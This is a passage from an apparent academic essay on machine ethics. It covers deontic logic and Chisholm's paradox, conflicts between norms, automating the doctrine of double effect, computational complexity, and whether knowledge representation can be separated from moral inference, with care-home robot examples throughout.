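- Every tautology of ordinary logic is an axiom.
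- O(P → Q) → (O(P) → O(Q)). If it ought to be that P brings Q with it, and P ought to be the case, then Q ought to be the case.
- O(P) → ¬O(¬P). Nothing is both obligatory and prohibited.

It also has two inference rules, modus ponens and a rule that turns any theorem P into O(P). The second rule applies only to what logic alone can prove. Without that limit, a robot that saw a man drowning could conclude that he ought to be drowning.

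Logicians usually explain SDL in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. O(P) is true when P holds in every ideal world. The third axiom then requires that at least one ideal world exists.

### Jones and his neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives Chisholm's sentences with their most natural encoding, where g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

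1. Jones ought to go. O(g)
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming. O(g → t)
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. ¬g → O(¬t)
4. Jones doesn't go. ¬g

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when another obligation has been violated. All four sentences could easily be true together, but SDL leads from them to a contradiction:

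5. O(g) → O(t) (from 2, by the second axiom)
6. O(t) (from 1 and 5, by modus ponens)
7. O(¬t) (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
8. ¬O(¬t) (from 6, by the third axiom)

The care home's robot could easily end up in Jones's position. It ought to give a resident her tablet at eight. If it gives the tablet, it ought to record a dose, and if it doesn't, it ought not to record one. At eight the robot is stuck in a broken lift, so it doesn't give the tablet. In SDL, it follows that the robot both ought to record the dose and ought not to record it.

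The problem might come from a bad translation, which would make it a fault of representation. Sentences 2 and 3 are both conditional duties, but the encoding puts O in front of the whole conditional in sentence 2 and only in front of the second half in sentence 3. SDL has one conditional and one operator, so each sentence has two natural encodings, giving four combinations.

| Encoding of 2 | Encoding of 3 | Logical fault | Jones's duty about telling |
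|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | Contradiction | To tell them and not to tell them |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1 | To tell them he is coming |
| g → O(t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | 2 follows from 4 | Not to tell them |
| g → O(t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1, and 2 follows from 4 | None |

Three of the four encodings are consistent, but each makes at least one sentence redundant. In ordinary logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so g → O(t) follows from the fact that Jones stays at home. So does g → O(¬t). Similarly, because g → (¬g → ¬t) is a tautology, O(g) entails O(¬g → ¬t) in SDL, and it entails O(¬g → t) for the same reason. These encodings have lost what the English sentences meant, because the same premises also support their opposites.

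They also lead to bad advice. Under the second encoding, a man who stays at home ought to announce his arrival, and the care robot ought to record a dose it never gave. The third encoding correctly yields O(¬t), but SDL combines this with O(g) to produce O(g ∧ ¬t), so Jones ought to turn up unannounced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this kind of result the "pragmatic oddity". In its example, someone has a duty both to keep a promise and to apologise for breaking it.

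Dropping the third axiom doesn't help either. The first encoding would still yield both O(t) and O(¬t), which together imply O(t ∧ ¬t) in SDL. Since anything follows from a contradiction, everything becomes obligatory.

Other proposed repairs track when each duty applies, or separate acts from circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers both with an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. A neighbourhood ought to have no dogs. It ought to be that if it has no dogs, it has no warning signs, but if it has dogs, it ought to have warning signs. The neighbourhood does have dogs. The same contradiction arises, although everything holds at the same time and nobody acts.

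### Ranking the four worlds

Since no encoding in SDL works, the repair has to change what follows from what. Dyadic deontic logic does so by taking a conditional duty as its basic statement, written O(A|B) and read "A is obligatory given B". On a reading that Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, O(A|B) is true when A holds in all the best worlds in which B holds. This requires a ranking of worlds from better to worse, where SDL only separates the ideal from the rest. For Jones there are four:

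1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He stays at home and tells them he is coming.

He goes in the best world, so O(g) holds. The better of the two worlds where he goes is the one where he tells them, so O(t|g) holds. The better of the two where he stays at home is the one where he keeps quiet, so O(¬t|¬g) holds. All three still hold if he actually stays at home, so the four sentences are consistent.

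None of the sentences is redundant, either. Swapping the last two worlds makes only the third sentence false, swapping the first two makes only the second false, and moving the third world to the top makes only the first false. The fourth sentence doesn't depend on the ranking.

Jones still has to decide whether to pick up the phone. He isn't going, and O(¬t|¬g) holds, but on the best-worlds reading it doesn't follow that he ought not to tell them. That inference, called factual detachment, is invalid because an unconditional duty depends on the best worlds of all, where Jones goes and tells. O(t) therefore remains true even though he isn't going. It follows by deontic detachment, the inference from O(g) and O(t|g) to O(t), which is valid on this reading. Allowing both kinds of detachment without restriction would bring the contradiction back.

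Some logicians keep factual detachment and give up deontic detachment. They have trouble with the case of a man who is going to kill his mother and who, if he kills her, ought to do it gently. Factual detachment then implies that he has an actual duty to kill her gently, even though he could avoid killing her at all.

A compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. This handles Doe's case, because he can still leave his mother alone. Jones's case is harder, because people normally phone before they set out, when they could still go. The care robot in the lift would need to know whether it has missed the dose or is only late. Under this compromise, the case description must also specify which facts are still open, which returns part of the problem to whoever describes the case.

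José Carmo and Andrew Jones propose a more elaborate repair, with one operator for ideal duties and another for actual ones. On their account, someone who has decided to break a promise ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which of the two duties should guide action. Nobody can follow both, because that would mean both apologising and not apologising. A person might live with the ambiguity, but a robot's programmer has to choose which operator determines what the robot does.

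### A duty to kill Mary

The same structure appears in European data protection law. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for testing different deontic logics on the same norms with existing theorem provers. In the paper's example, the law requires a company to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data it has processed unlawfully. An agreement with the customer requires the company to keep the data if the processing is lawful. The company has processed the data of a European called Peter unlawfully.

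Benzmüller and colleagues first encoded all this in SDL. A model finder, which looks for a situation where every statement is true, found none, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. Provers also confirmed that the company must erase Peter's data and that it must keep them. They even confirmed a duty to kill Mary, another person in the program, although none of the norms mentions killing.

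The team then rewrote the norms in system E, a dyadic deontic logic by Lennart Åqvist that uses the best-worlds reading. This time, the model finder found a situation in which all the statements were true. The provers ran out of time without deriving a contradiction, and the duty to kill Mary no longer followed.

Their test in system E doesn't include the question the company would ask, which is whether it must erase Peter's data. The system's definitions give the awkward answer that the company has an unconditional duty to keep the data, because in the best worlds it processes them lawfully and keeps them. The duty to erase appears only if somebody asks what is obligatory given the unlawful processing. System E is a large improvement because it removes the contradiction, but it gives the right instruction only to a user who knows which condition to put into the question.

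### A stop sign outside a military base

Chisholm's sentences conflict only because SDL mishandles them, but real norms sometimes do conflict. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, considers a traffic law that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another that forbids stopping in front of military bases. If a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base, a driver who reaches it is required both to stop and not to stop.

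Many logicians have tried to let a system contain such a conflict without making everything obligatory. Paraconsistent logics, for instance, allow a statement to be both true and false, but most of them lose useful inferences as a result. If Smith ought to fight in a war or do alternative service, and ought not to fight, he presumably ought to do alternative service, but most of these logics don't support that conclusion. Other logics keep ordinary truth and falsehood but weaken the principles about duties. In one of them, a duty to do something implies a duty to do whatever that act logically requires, but only if the act is permissible.

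Wright tests that logic on a minor who has intentionally killed someone. One statute requires courts to punish intentional killers, another forbids them to punish minors, and the only punishment is incarceration. The logic yields both a duty to punish her and a duty not to, but blocks the conclusion that she must go to prison. Wright thinks this misses the point of admitting the conflict. Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable, which is false as a description of actual law. Wright reads the claim as a demand that, when two laws conflict, a legal authority narrow one of them or rank them.

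Wright's own proposal, like the care home's defeasible rule about refusals, relies on a non-monotonic logic. The program works out every consistent set of conclusions that the rules and facts support. For the young killer there are two, one with a duty to punish and one without. A sceptical reasoner would accept only what both sets share, that she is a minor and has killed someone, and would leave her punishment undecided. Wright instead requires a credulous reasoner, which must adopt exactly one set. The choice must be justifiable by reference to authoritative laws, orders or judgments, and it determines whether the conclusion about prison follows.

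This is persuasive for courts and legislatures, which have time to deliberate. A self-driving car approaching the base has only a few seconds to act and cannot change the law. Bringsjord and colleagues would have the machine suspend its behaviour and consult a human, but that would leave the car stopped in front of the base. A tolerant logic would at least let it keep reasoning about the cyclist behind it. Perhaps the car should tolerate the conflict while driving and report it afterwards to someone who can change the law.

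Either way, the car has all the facts and laws, and its conduct depends on how it reasons from a conflict. But Wright's remedy ends with an authority changing or ranking the norms, and those changes belong in the knowledge base. Better inference alone therefore does not solve the problem that inference exposes.

### Harm as a means

A machine may also have to reach opposite verdicts on two acts that kill the same number of people and save the same number. The doctrine of double effect is a principle for such cases. It permits some acts that cause harm as a side effect, but forbids using the harm to achieve the good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned it into conditions that a theorem prover can check:

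- The act is not forbidden in itself.
- Its net benefit exceeds a fixed threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They tried the program on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it, which kills him.

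Both acts satisfy the first three conditions, so the verdict depends on whether the third person's death is a means. To test this, the program removes every formula that mentions him and checks whether the other two still survive. In the switching case they survive, because the trolley still goes down the empty track, so his death was a side effect. In the pushing case they die, because nothing stops the trolley, so his death was a means. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing. Each simulation took about a second, and checking the conditions took less than another second.

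This is better evidence for the inference side than the hospital example, because the program has to work out how each death relates to the rescue, rather than look up forbidden acts listed in the code. A reasoner that only counted deaths would treat the two acts alike.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied a good deal by hand, however. They set the value of each death at −1 and of everything else at 0, chose a threshold of 0.5, and wrote the axioms about how trolleys move and where everyone stands. They also gave the agent its duty to save the two people, on the grounds that experimenters often give human subjects the same instruction. The agent's intention follows from that duty. Under one of their inference rules, an agent intends to fulfil a duty if it has the duty, believes that it has it and knows that it is in the relevant situation, although many people meet all three conditions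 without intending to fulfil the duty.

For a machine of another design, somebody would have to find out what it intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and meant to do it, so only the other complies with the doctrine. An observer who sees only the cars' movements cannot tell which one complies.

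The reasoning is incomplete too. The program cannot handle uncertainty, and they call its test for means "far from perfect". The test removes everything involved in the bad effect, so it can give an unintuitive answer when the good effect involves some of the same objects. They also left out a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act at all, because it requires computationally hard reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

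### The cost of reasoning

A correct rule is of little use if a robot cannot apply it in time. Each trolley simulation used fewer than 40 formulas, but Bringsjord and colleagues expected a full application to need up to four million. They thought theorem provers were already fast enough for that. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke is far less optimistic in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*.

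Stenseke starts with the example of a salad bar. A customer who scores each ingredient separately, and takes everything above a certain score, has to consider each ingredient only once. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple can both score highly and be disgusting together. To be certain of finding the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients allow 2³⁰ − 1, or about 1.07 billion. At one per second, this takes about 34 years. A customer who could consider a billion combinations per second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and over 36 years for 60.

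A care robot planning its tasks for the night has a similar problem if the value of one task depends on the others. Waking a resident to give her a tablet may be worthwhile, unless the robot will also wake her an hour later to measure her blood pressure.

Computer scientists sort problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, n:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. These count as tractable.
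- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if it has no quick way to find one.
- NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding the best salad is one. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial method exists for any of them.
- Undecidable problems have no algorithm that gives the right answer in every case.

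Stenseke examines three families of ethical theory and finds intractable or undecidable problems in each. A consequentialist machine has to search through combinations of actions, infer causes from probabilities, and plan in a changing environment that it can only partly observe. A rule-following machine has trouble with very general rules, with other agents who adapt their behaviour to its own, and with the logic and the meanings of its moral terms. A machine that acquires virtues has to learn them, which also takes a lot of computation. Stenseke finds most of these problems intractable, especially for a machine that must satisfy the theory perfectly, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

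Some of this computation happens before the moral reasoner starts. Inferring causes and coping with a partly hidden environment are ways of finding out the facts, so they can be counted as part of the representation problem. Complexity classes also describe the worst case. Benzmüller and colleagues used provers for higher-order logic, which is undecidable, yet the provers found the contradiction in Peter's case within milliseconds. The same tools were unresponsive on similar tests in a logic of action and time that requires infinite models. How long a robot will take therefore depends heavily on the cases it meets and the logic it uses.

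A designer could also settle for an approximate answer. This can suit a consequentialist robot, since little is lost by choosing a plan that does almost as much good as possible. For some NP-hard problems, though, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard. Someone also has to decide what counts as close. A medication round that serves 29 of 30 residents is close if every resident counts equally, but not if the missed resident has epilepsy.

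The logicist programme is the least suited to approximation, because an action is either permissible or not, and an incomplete proof does not establish which. If time runs out, the robot has not established whether it may act. Doing nothing is its safest response only when it has no duty to act, which is rarely the case in an intensive care unit.

People face the same limits and often act well enough, so an adequate moral machine may still be possible even though a perfect one is not. But these limits undermine the idea that reasoning becomes routine once the machine has the facts and norms. A designer has to choose which shortcuts the machine takes, and different shortcuts can produce different verdicts from the same description.

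### Better logics and the work of encoding

Those who think representation is the main difficulty can answer that nobody has to use SDL. Logicians have known about its trouble with Jones since 1963 and have produced many alternatives. De Boer and Gabbay present one in *Two dimensional standard deontic logic*. They say it overcomes many of SDL's difficulties, including Chisholm's paradox and Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. They add that somebody could have presented their logic in the 1970s. If good logics have been possible for that long, the remaining work is presumably to encode norms and facts in one of them.

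The double effect program supports this reply up to a point. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had to write the test for means only once and could use it in both scenes, as with any good inference rule. Each new scene needs its own axioms, however, so the work of encoding grows with every new kind of situation. Bringsjord and colleagues also concede that their method does not work where people cannot formulate an ethical code.

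But the alternatives to SDL disagree about what Jones should do. Under factual detachment he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, and under deontic detachment he ought to tell them. Carmo and Jones's approach would give him one ideal duty and a different actual duty. All three start from the same four sentences, so a designer who picks a logic also picks a verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that different contrary-to-duty paradoxes may need different solutions, and Benzmüller and colleagues say the search for the most suitable deontic logic is still open.

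Chisholm's paradox does not show how many of a real machine's errors come from its logic. A robot in one care home needs only a logic that handles the cases arising there, and its designers can test several logics. But those cases would include contrary-to-duty obligations from the first day, because missed doses, late visits and broken promises are ordinary events in a care home.

A team also cannot choose the logic first and leave the encoding to somebody else. Suppose the care home's rule is "if you miss a dose, don't record one". A programmer can write it as an ordinary conditional with a duty in its second half, or as a dyadic duty that holds given a missed dose. To choose between them, the programmer has to know what the robot should conclude at five past eight, when it is in the lift and could still deliver the tablet.

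## The case that the two cannot be separated

A programmer can't encode the care home's rule about missed doses without knowing what the robot should conclude in the lift. Some researchers think all encoding depends in this way on the conclusions the machine should reach. They regard the line between what a machine knows and how it reasons as a design choice, so they think one can't ask which side is harder until a designer has drawn that line.

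The best-known argument for this view comes from general research on artificial intelligence. *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) lists five roles that a representation plays in a reasoning program. A representation stands in for the world, for example, and commits its users to thinking about the world in certain terms. It is also a partial theory of intelligent reasoning, so a designer who picks a representation also picks the sanctioned inferences, which the program may draw, and often the recommended inferences, which it should bother to draw. Classical logic sanctions inferring "the resident refuses and the resident refuses" from "the resident refuses", and so on without end, so a program also needs guidance on which inferences are worth drawing.

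The main example is medical diagnosis. MYCIN's designers wrote down rules that lead from symptoms to diseases. The designers of INTERNIST, a program for the same kind of task, wrote down a typical case of each disease and had the program match patients against these cases. Both teams could have interviewed the same doctor and still built programs that reason differently.

The effect appears even in a single formula. In classical logic these two are equivalent:

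- X₁ ∧ X₂ ∧ X₃ → X₄
- ¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₄ ∨ ¬X₃

But the upper formula looks like a procedure for establishing X₄, and some programming languages use that form to direct their search. The lower formula doesn't provide this guidance. A lemma, a result that somebody has already proved, is just as hard to classify as representation or inference. It adds nothing to what follows from the axioms, but it replaces a long chain of deductions with one step. If a robot has two seconds to decide, adding a lemma to its knowledge base could determine whether it reaches a verdict in time.

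Patrick Hayes, one of the two people who first described the frame problem, thought representation and inference could be separated. In his view, a notation counts as a representation because someone can state what its sentences mean, and efficient search is a separate subject. Davis and colleagues object that he excludes the other issues merely by definition. Hayes's division seems to work for lemmas, which change a program's speed but not what it can conclude. It works less well when a change of notation changes the verdict.

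### One norm written two ways

A machine ethics system might have the norm "breaking a promise is wrong unless keeping it endangers a life" and need to decide whether Ruth acted wrongly (w). She promised to drive a neighbour to the airport and didn't turn up. The knowledge base records that she broke her promise (b) but contains nothing about whether keeping it would have endangered a life (d).

A programmer can write the norm as an ordinary premise:

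(b ∧ ¬d) → w

To apply modus ponens, the reasoner needs both b and ¬d, but it has only b. It therefore cannot derive either that Ruth acted wrongly or that she didn't.

The programmer could instead use default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default rule has three parts:

b : ¬d / w

This means that if b is known, and ¬d is consistent with everything known, the reasoner may conclude w. Nothing in the knowledge base conflicts with ¬d, so the verdict is "wrong". Suppose someone then adds that Ruth's father had collapsed and she was keeping him alive until the ambulance came. Now ¬d conflicts with the knowledge base, so the reasoner withdraws its verdict.

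The machine can also conclude "wrong" from the same missing information by using the closed-world assumption. *Knowledge Representation* describes this as the assumption that a representation contains all the facts of a certain kind, so a missing one counts as false. The machine therefore adds ¬d to its facts, and the ordinary premise then yields w. Unlike the default rule, the closed-world assumption commits the machine to the claim that nobody was in danger.

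All three versions start from the same English norm and the same record of what Ruth did, but they differ in who must account for the norm's exceptions. With the ordinary premise, whoever describes a case must state that no life was in danger and rule out every other exception in the norm. With the default rule, that person only has to mention anything unusual that happened, because the rules already assume that no exception applies otherwise.

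Sartor (2018), in *Defeasibility in the law*, points out that a hierarchy of defaults needs far fewer rules than a system with one rule for every fully specified situation. If ten yes-or-no circumstances could each excuse a broken promise, the system with one rule per situation would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, while the hierarchy would need one general rule and ten exceptions.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) explains that many machine ethics systems use answer set programming, a style of logic programming in which "not" before a condition means that the machine can safely assume the condition is false. The language also has a stricter negation, which requires proof that the condition is false. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, who devised this semantics, illustrated the difference with John McCarthy's example of a school bus that may cross a railway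 line if no train is coming. With the weaker "not", the bus also crosses when the driver's view is blocked, because it has no information about a train.

So one symbol in the program determines whether the children cross. Choosing it is a moral judgement, because the programmer has to compare the harm of acting on a false assumption with the harm of not acting. For broken promises, it may be tolerable to presume that nobody's life was at stake. But if a care robot presumes a tablet is safe to skip because its database lists no danger, a resident could have a seizure.

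A designer can even write a norm as a description. Neufeld (2022), in *Defeasible Reasoning over Facts and Norms*, distinguishes explicit norms, such as "p is obligatory", from implicit ones, such as "always p". If a robot's knowledge base contains "the robot always gives the tablet at eight", a missed dose makes that statement false, but the robot has no recorded duty that it violated. Such a robot would escape Chisholm's paradox only because it cannot consistently represent a violation.

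### Does a mobility scooter count as a vehicle?

Some norms govern actions, and others classify things. "A bicycle counts as a vehicle" requires nothing by itself, but combined with "no vehicles in the park" it bars cyclists.

The park rule comes from a lecture that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published in 1958. He observed that the rule plainly covers a car, and asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he used the phrase "open texture" to describe how general words have clear cases but also borderline ones that no drafting can eliminate. "Vehicle" is not a thick term, so even plain descriptive words have this problem. Hart thought that logic can establish what follows once somebody has classified a particular thing, but cannot settle how to classify it.

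Suppose a robot at the park gate wrongly turns away a man on a mobility scooter. If its vision system put "vehicle" in the case description, the error looks like one of representation. But the description might have listed only wheels, a motor and a walking-pace top speed, and the reasoner might have derived "vehicle" from a norm that anything with wheels and a motor counts as one. The robot would still turn the man away, but the fault would lie in a norm or in how the reasoner applied it.

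Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart the same year, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the clear cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck has every feature of a vehicle, and we can see why the rule might not apply to it only by asking what the rule is for. A designer could classify the memorial as not a vehicle, or classify it as a vehicle and add an exception for memorials. Both give the right verdict, and nothing about the truck favours one over the other.

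Classifications like these can also change while the facts stay the same. Davis and colleagues note that INTERNIST's designers had to decide what to count as a disease, citing alcoholism, chronic fatigue syndrome and homosexuality as disputed cases. The American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from its list of disorders in 1973. A program using the older list would have diagnosed a disorder in a patient who was healthy by the newer one.

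Open texture affects some cases more than others. A delivery van is clearly a vehicle, and most refusals of a tablet are clear too. But classifying a borderline case could be called either representation or reasoning, and the choice seems arbitrary.

### Programs that learn from cases

Bruce McLaren built two programs that reason by comparing cases, and he left the verdict to people. Truth-Teller takes two stories about someone deciding whether to tell the truth, matches up the reasons in each, and writes a comparison. SIROCCO takes a case in engineering ethics and retrieves earlier decisions by the ethics board of the American National Society of Professional Engineers, along with the provisions of the society's code that seem relevant.

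He thought provisions such as the duty to hold public safety paramount are too abstract to apply by deduction, and that the board gives them meaning by deciding cases. If he is right, adding a decided case to SIROCCO gives the program another fact about what the board decided and also changes how it interprets the provision from then on. But a person has to transcribe each case into a restricted vocabulary before SIROCCO can use it, so even this program has a boundary between describing a case and comparing it with others.

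GenEth, the Andersons' program for finding ethical principles, starts from cases on which ethicists agree. People choose the ethically relevant features and score each action on them, and the program searches for a principle that gives the agreed answer in every case. The Andersons had earlier used this approach in MedEthEx, which advises a health worker whose patient has refused treatment. With three duties to consider, there were 18 possible cases, and MedEthEx learned a principle that covered them all from only four. The principle was that the health worker should challenge the refusal if it was less than fully autonomous and if accepting it would either harm the patient or seriously fail to serve the patient's good.

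The learning is inference, but the features limit which principles it can find. Suppose none of the features represents privacy, and ethicists give opposite answers in two cases that differ only in privacy. Both cases get the same scores, so no principle based on those scores can be right about both. The engineers would see this as a failure of learning, but they would fix it by adding a feature.

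Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, give an example in which one can watch the rules change. A trainer teaches a customer service chatbot which sales messages are unethical:

1. A message praises a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence. The trainer marks it unethical, and the program's first rule condemns every answer.
2. Another message has supporting evidence, and the trainer marks it acceptable. The program now condemns only answers without evidence.
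3. "Without our product you become fat" exploits emotions and spreads a false belief. The trainer marks it unethical.
4. A message exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. The trainer marks it acceptable, and the program adds a rule against false beliefs but none against exploiting emotions.

Yet Dyoub and colleagues say that manipulating customers by deliberately evoking fear or sadness is unethical, and they wanted the chatbot to learn this. The label "exploits emotions" may be too coarse, because it covers both harmless appeals and manipulation. Or the label may be fine and the trainer chose a bad fourth example. The rules that the program inferred during training then go into the knowledge base, where the chatbot uses them as premises.

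### Hal's insulin

Researchers have also encoded one moral problem in two quite different ways. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon die without more. Carla, who is also diabetic, has insulin in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon ask whether Hal may take the insulin and whether he must then compensate Carla.

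Atkinson and Bench-Capon use value-based argumentation, in which the strength of an argument depends on the values it promotes or demotes. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, traces the idea to the philosopher Chaïm Perelman. Atkinson and Bench-Capon set out 13 arguments about Hal and Carla and record which arguments attack which others. One argument says that Hal should take Carla's insulin because otherwise he will die. Another attacks it on the grounds that Carla will die if she cannot afford a replacement. The values are life and freedom, and a person who runs out of money loses freedom. An attack succeeds unless the audience prefers the value behind the attacked argument to the value behind the attacking one.

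The verdict depends on who has money. If life outranks freedom and both people count equally, Atkinson and Bench-Capon get these results:

| Hal has money | Carla has money | Taking the insulin | Compensating Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not justified | Impossible |
| No | Yes | Required | Impossible |
| Yes | No | Required | Required |
| Yes | Yes | Required | Optional |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's system hardly fits the usual picture, in which a verdict follows from a description and a set of norms. Its input contains no norm against burglary. They follow R. M. Hare in treating norms as an output of serious moral reasoning, which people extract afterwards for use in similar cases. Facts also enter as arguments. "Carla has money" attacks the argument that she will die, and it carries the value "truth", which every audience must rank highest.

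When neither person has money, the verdict also depends on the direction of a single attack. The argument from Carla's death attacks the argument from Hal's death, but there is no attack the other way. Since the two lives count equally, the attack succeeds, and taking the insulin is not justified. If each argument attacked the other, the method would return two acceptable sets of arguments, one in favour of taking it and one against, just as it does for compensation when both have money. The facts, the values and the method of evaluation would all be unchanged. The attack is stored as data, but it determines which reason has to answer the other. (Atkinson and Bench-Capon still call taking the insulin excusable here, because Hal cannot know whether Carla has money.)

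According to Dyoub and colleagues, the logician Marek Sergot thought that this encoding works badly and doesn't scale. He re-encoded the problem as defeasible conditional imperatives, which are conditional commands that allow exceptions, and implemented it in answer set programming. An example would be "If you will die without insulin, take some." A command is neither true nor false, so a designer who adopts this notation also needs an account of what it means for one command to follow from others. *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* notes that deontic logicians have been unsure for decades whether they are studying norms or only descriptive sentences about norms.

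Sergot's system takes norms as input, whereas Atkinson and Bench-Capon's produces them as output. Although everyone agrees about what happened to Hal, an error in "the norms" would therefore be a faulty input in the first system and a faulty result in the second.

### Neural networks

The systems described so far at least have a file somewhere that contains facts or rules. A neural network doesn't. *Taking Principles Seriously* contrasts machines that learn values statistically from examples with machines that apply formalised principles. A network of the first type computes its output through many steps of roughly this form:

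h = f(Wx + c)

Here x is a list of numbers that encodes the input, W and c contain numbers that the network has learned, and f is a simple fixed function. The result, h, becomes the input to the next step. Training adjusts the learned numbers to improve the final outputs. The same numbers that make a network respond to the word "epilepsy" also help determine whether it recommends telling the nurse. MYCIN's engineers could remove the rules about infections and keep the inference engine, but a network has no such division between knowledge and inference.

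Neural networks may store some facts in places that researchers can find. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But the edited weights also contribute to other outputs, and nobody has found a layer that contains only facts or only inference.

Researchers can still separate types of error by changing the input. Suppose a language model that advises care staff receives three versions of a case:

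1. Mrs Hall has refused her carbamazepine this evening.
2. The same, plus the statement that this drug controls her epilepsy and that missing a dose could cause a seizure.
3. The same again, plus the home's norms about refusals.

If the model advises silence in the first version and tells the staff to call the nurse in the second, it probably lacked the fact about the drug or failed to use it. If it still advises silence in the third, it had everything it needed but failed to apply it. Researchers can make the inference harder by adding exceptions to the norms while keeping the facts the same.

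One difficulty is that stating a fact also hints that it matters. A model might know what carbamazepine is for and still need the reminder. Researchers can partly control for this by adding true but irrelevant statements, such as the colour of the tablets, and checking whether the answer changes. These tests do not require them to find a boundary between representation and inference inside the network.

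### Drawing the line for one machine

Defenders of the other two positions can accept nearly all of this and reply that the boundary between representation and inference still exists, even if it can be moved. Once engineers have built a particular system, they can specify what its case descriptions must contain and count the errors of representation and of inference separately. Davis and colleagues themselves draw a similar distinction when they warn that sound inference cannot prevent errors, because every model of the world is imperfect, and that it only ensures "that inference is not the source of that error". This warning makes sense only if the two sources of error can sometimes be told apart.

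The promise norm shows how well the reply works. In an invented test, 100 people break promises, and in 10 of the cases keeping the promise would have endangered a life. The descriptions mention the danger in 6 of those 10 cases and mention no danger in the other 94. The right response is to call the act "wrong" in 90 cases and not to call it wrong in the other 10.

A machine with the ordinary premise never receives the information that nobody was in danger, so it never concludes "wrong" and makes 90 errors. A machine with the default rule concludes "wrong" in 94 cases and makes 4 errors. Complete descriptions would eliminate both machines' errors. Replacing the ordinary premise with the default rule would also fix all 90 of the first machine's errors, but would introduce 4 new ones. Component substitution therefore attributes the same 90 errors to both representation and inference.

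A specification can settle whether the 90 errors lie in the descriptions or in the premise. If it requires every description to state whether a life was in danger, the descriptions were at fault. If it requires them to mention danger only when there was some, those 90 descriptions were correct and the premise was the wrong one to use. Either answer is defensible, provided the engineers write the specification before they count the errors.

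Representation and inference are also hard to separate when a machine's rules change with its context. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues propose importing information about the reasoner's context in logical form and using it to update the encoding of its values. If the machine misjudges its context and loads the wrong rules, the error can be classified as one of representation or inference only if the specification defines whether context is part of the description.

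The reply refutes the claim that counting errors is meaningless. It doesn't support general claims about which part is harder, because the count applies to one system with one specification, and an engineer could change it by rewriting a single norm. The reply also assumes that people can write a correct description without first reaching the verdict. One way to test this is to ask people who disagree about a verdict to describe the case. If they agree about what Ruth did and what would have happened otherwise, the facts can be separated from the judgement. If they can only describe the nurse's remark as "deceit" or "tact", a specification that requires a correct description also requires the verdict.

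If a formal procedure can reach moral verdicts from non-moral facts, the moral judgement happens in the inference, and designers can keep it out of the description. The view that representation and inference are inseparable gains support if the verdict changes when the same act is worded differently.

People who think the difficulty lies in representation should expect most errors to disappear once the relevant facts are stated, while people who think it lies in inference should expect many to remain.

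Do errors persist when the inference is easy? The predictions here are the reverse of those for the previous question. If a system fails even when a single norm plainly applies and one step leads to the verdict, a better reasoner would not help much. If representation and inference are inseparable, the answers to both questions should vary with how the experimenter divides the facts from the norms.

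## Kant's universal law test in two formal systems

Immanuel Kant's universal law test is the best-known attempt to derive moral verdicts from non-moral facts by a formal procedure. It applies to maxims, the principles agents act on, such as "I will make a promise I don't mean to keep to get money". A maxim states an act, its purpose and, on some accounts, the circumstances. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tells people to act only on maxims that they can will as universal laws. The rule contains no list of forbidden acts, so a machine that applied it would have to work out a norm against lying instead of relying on a stored one.

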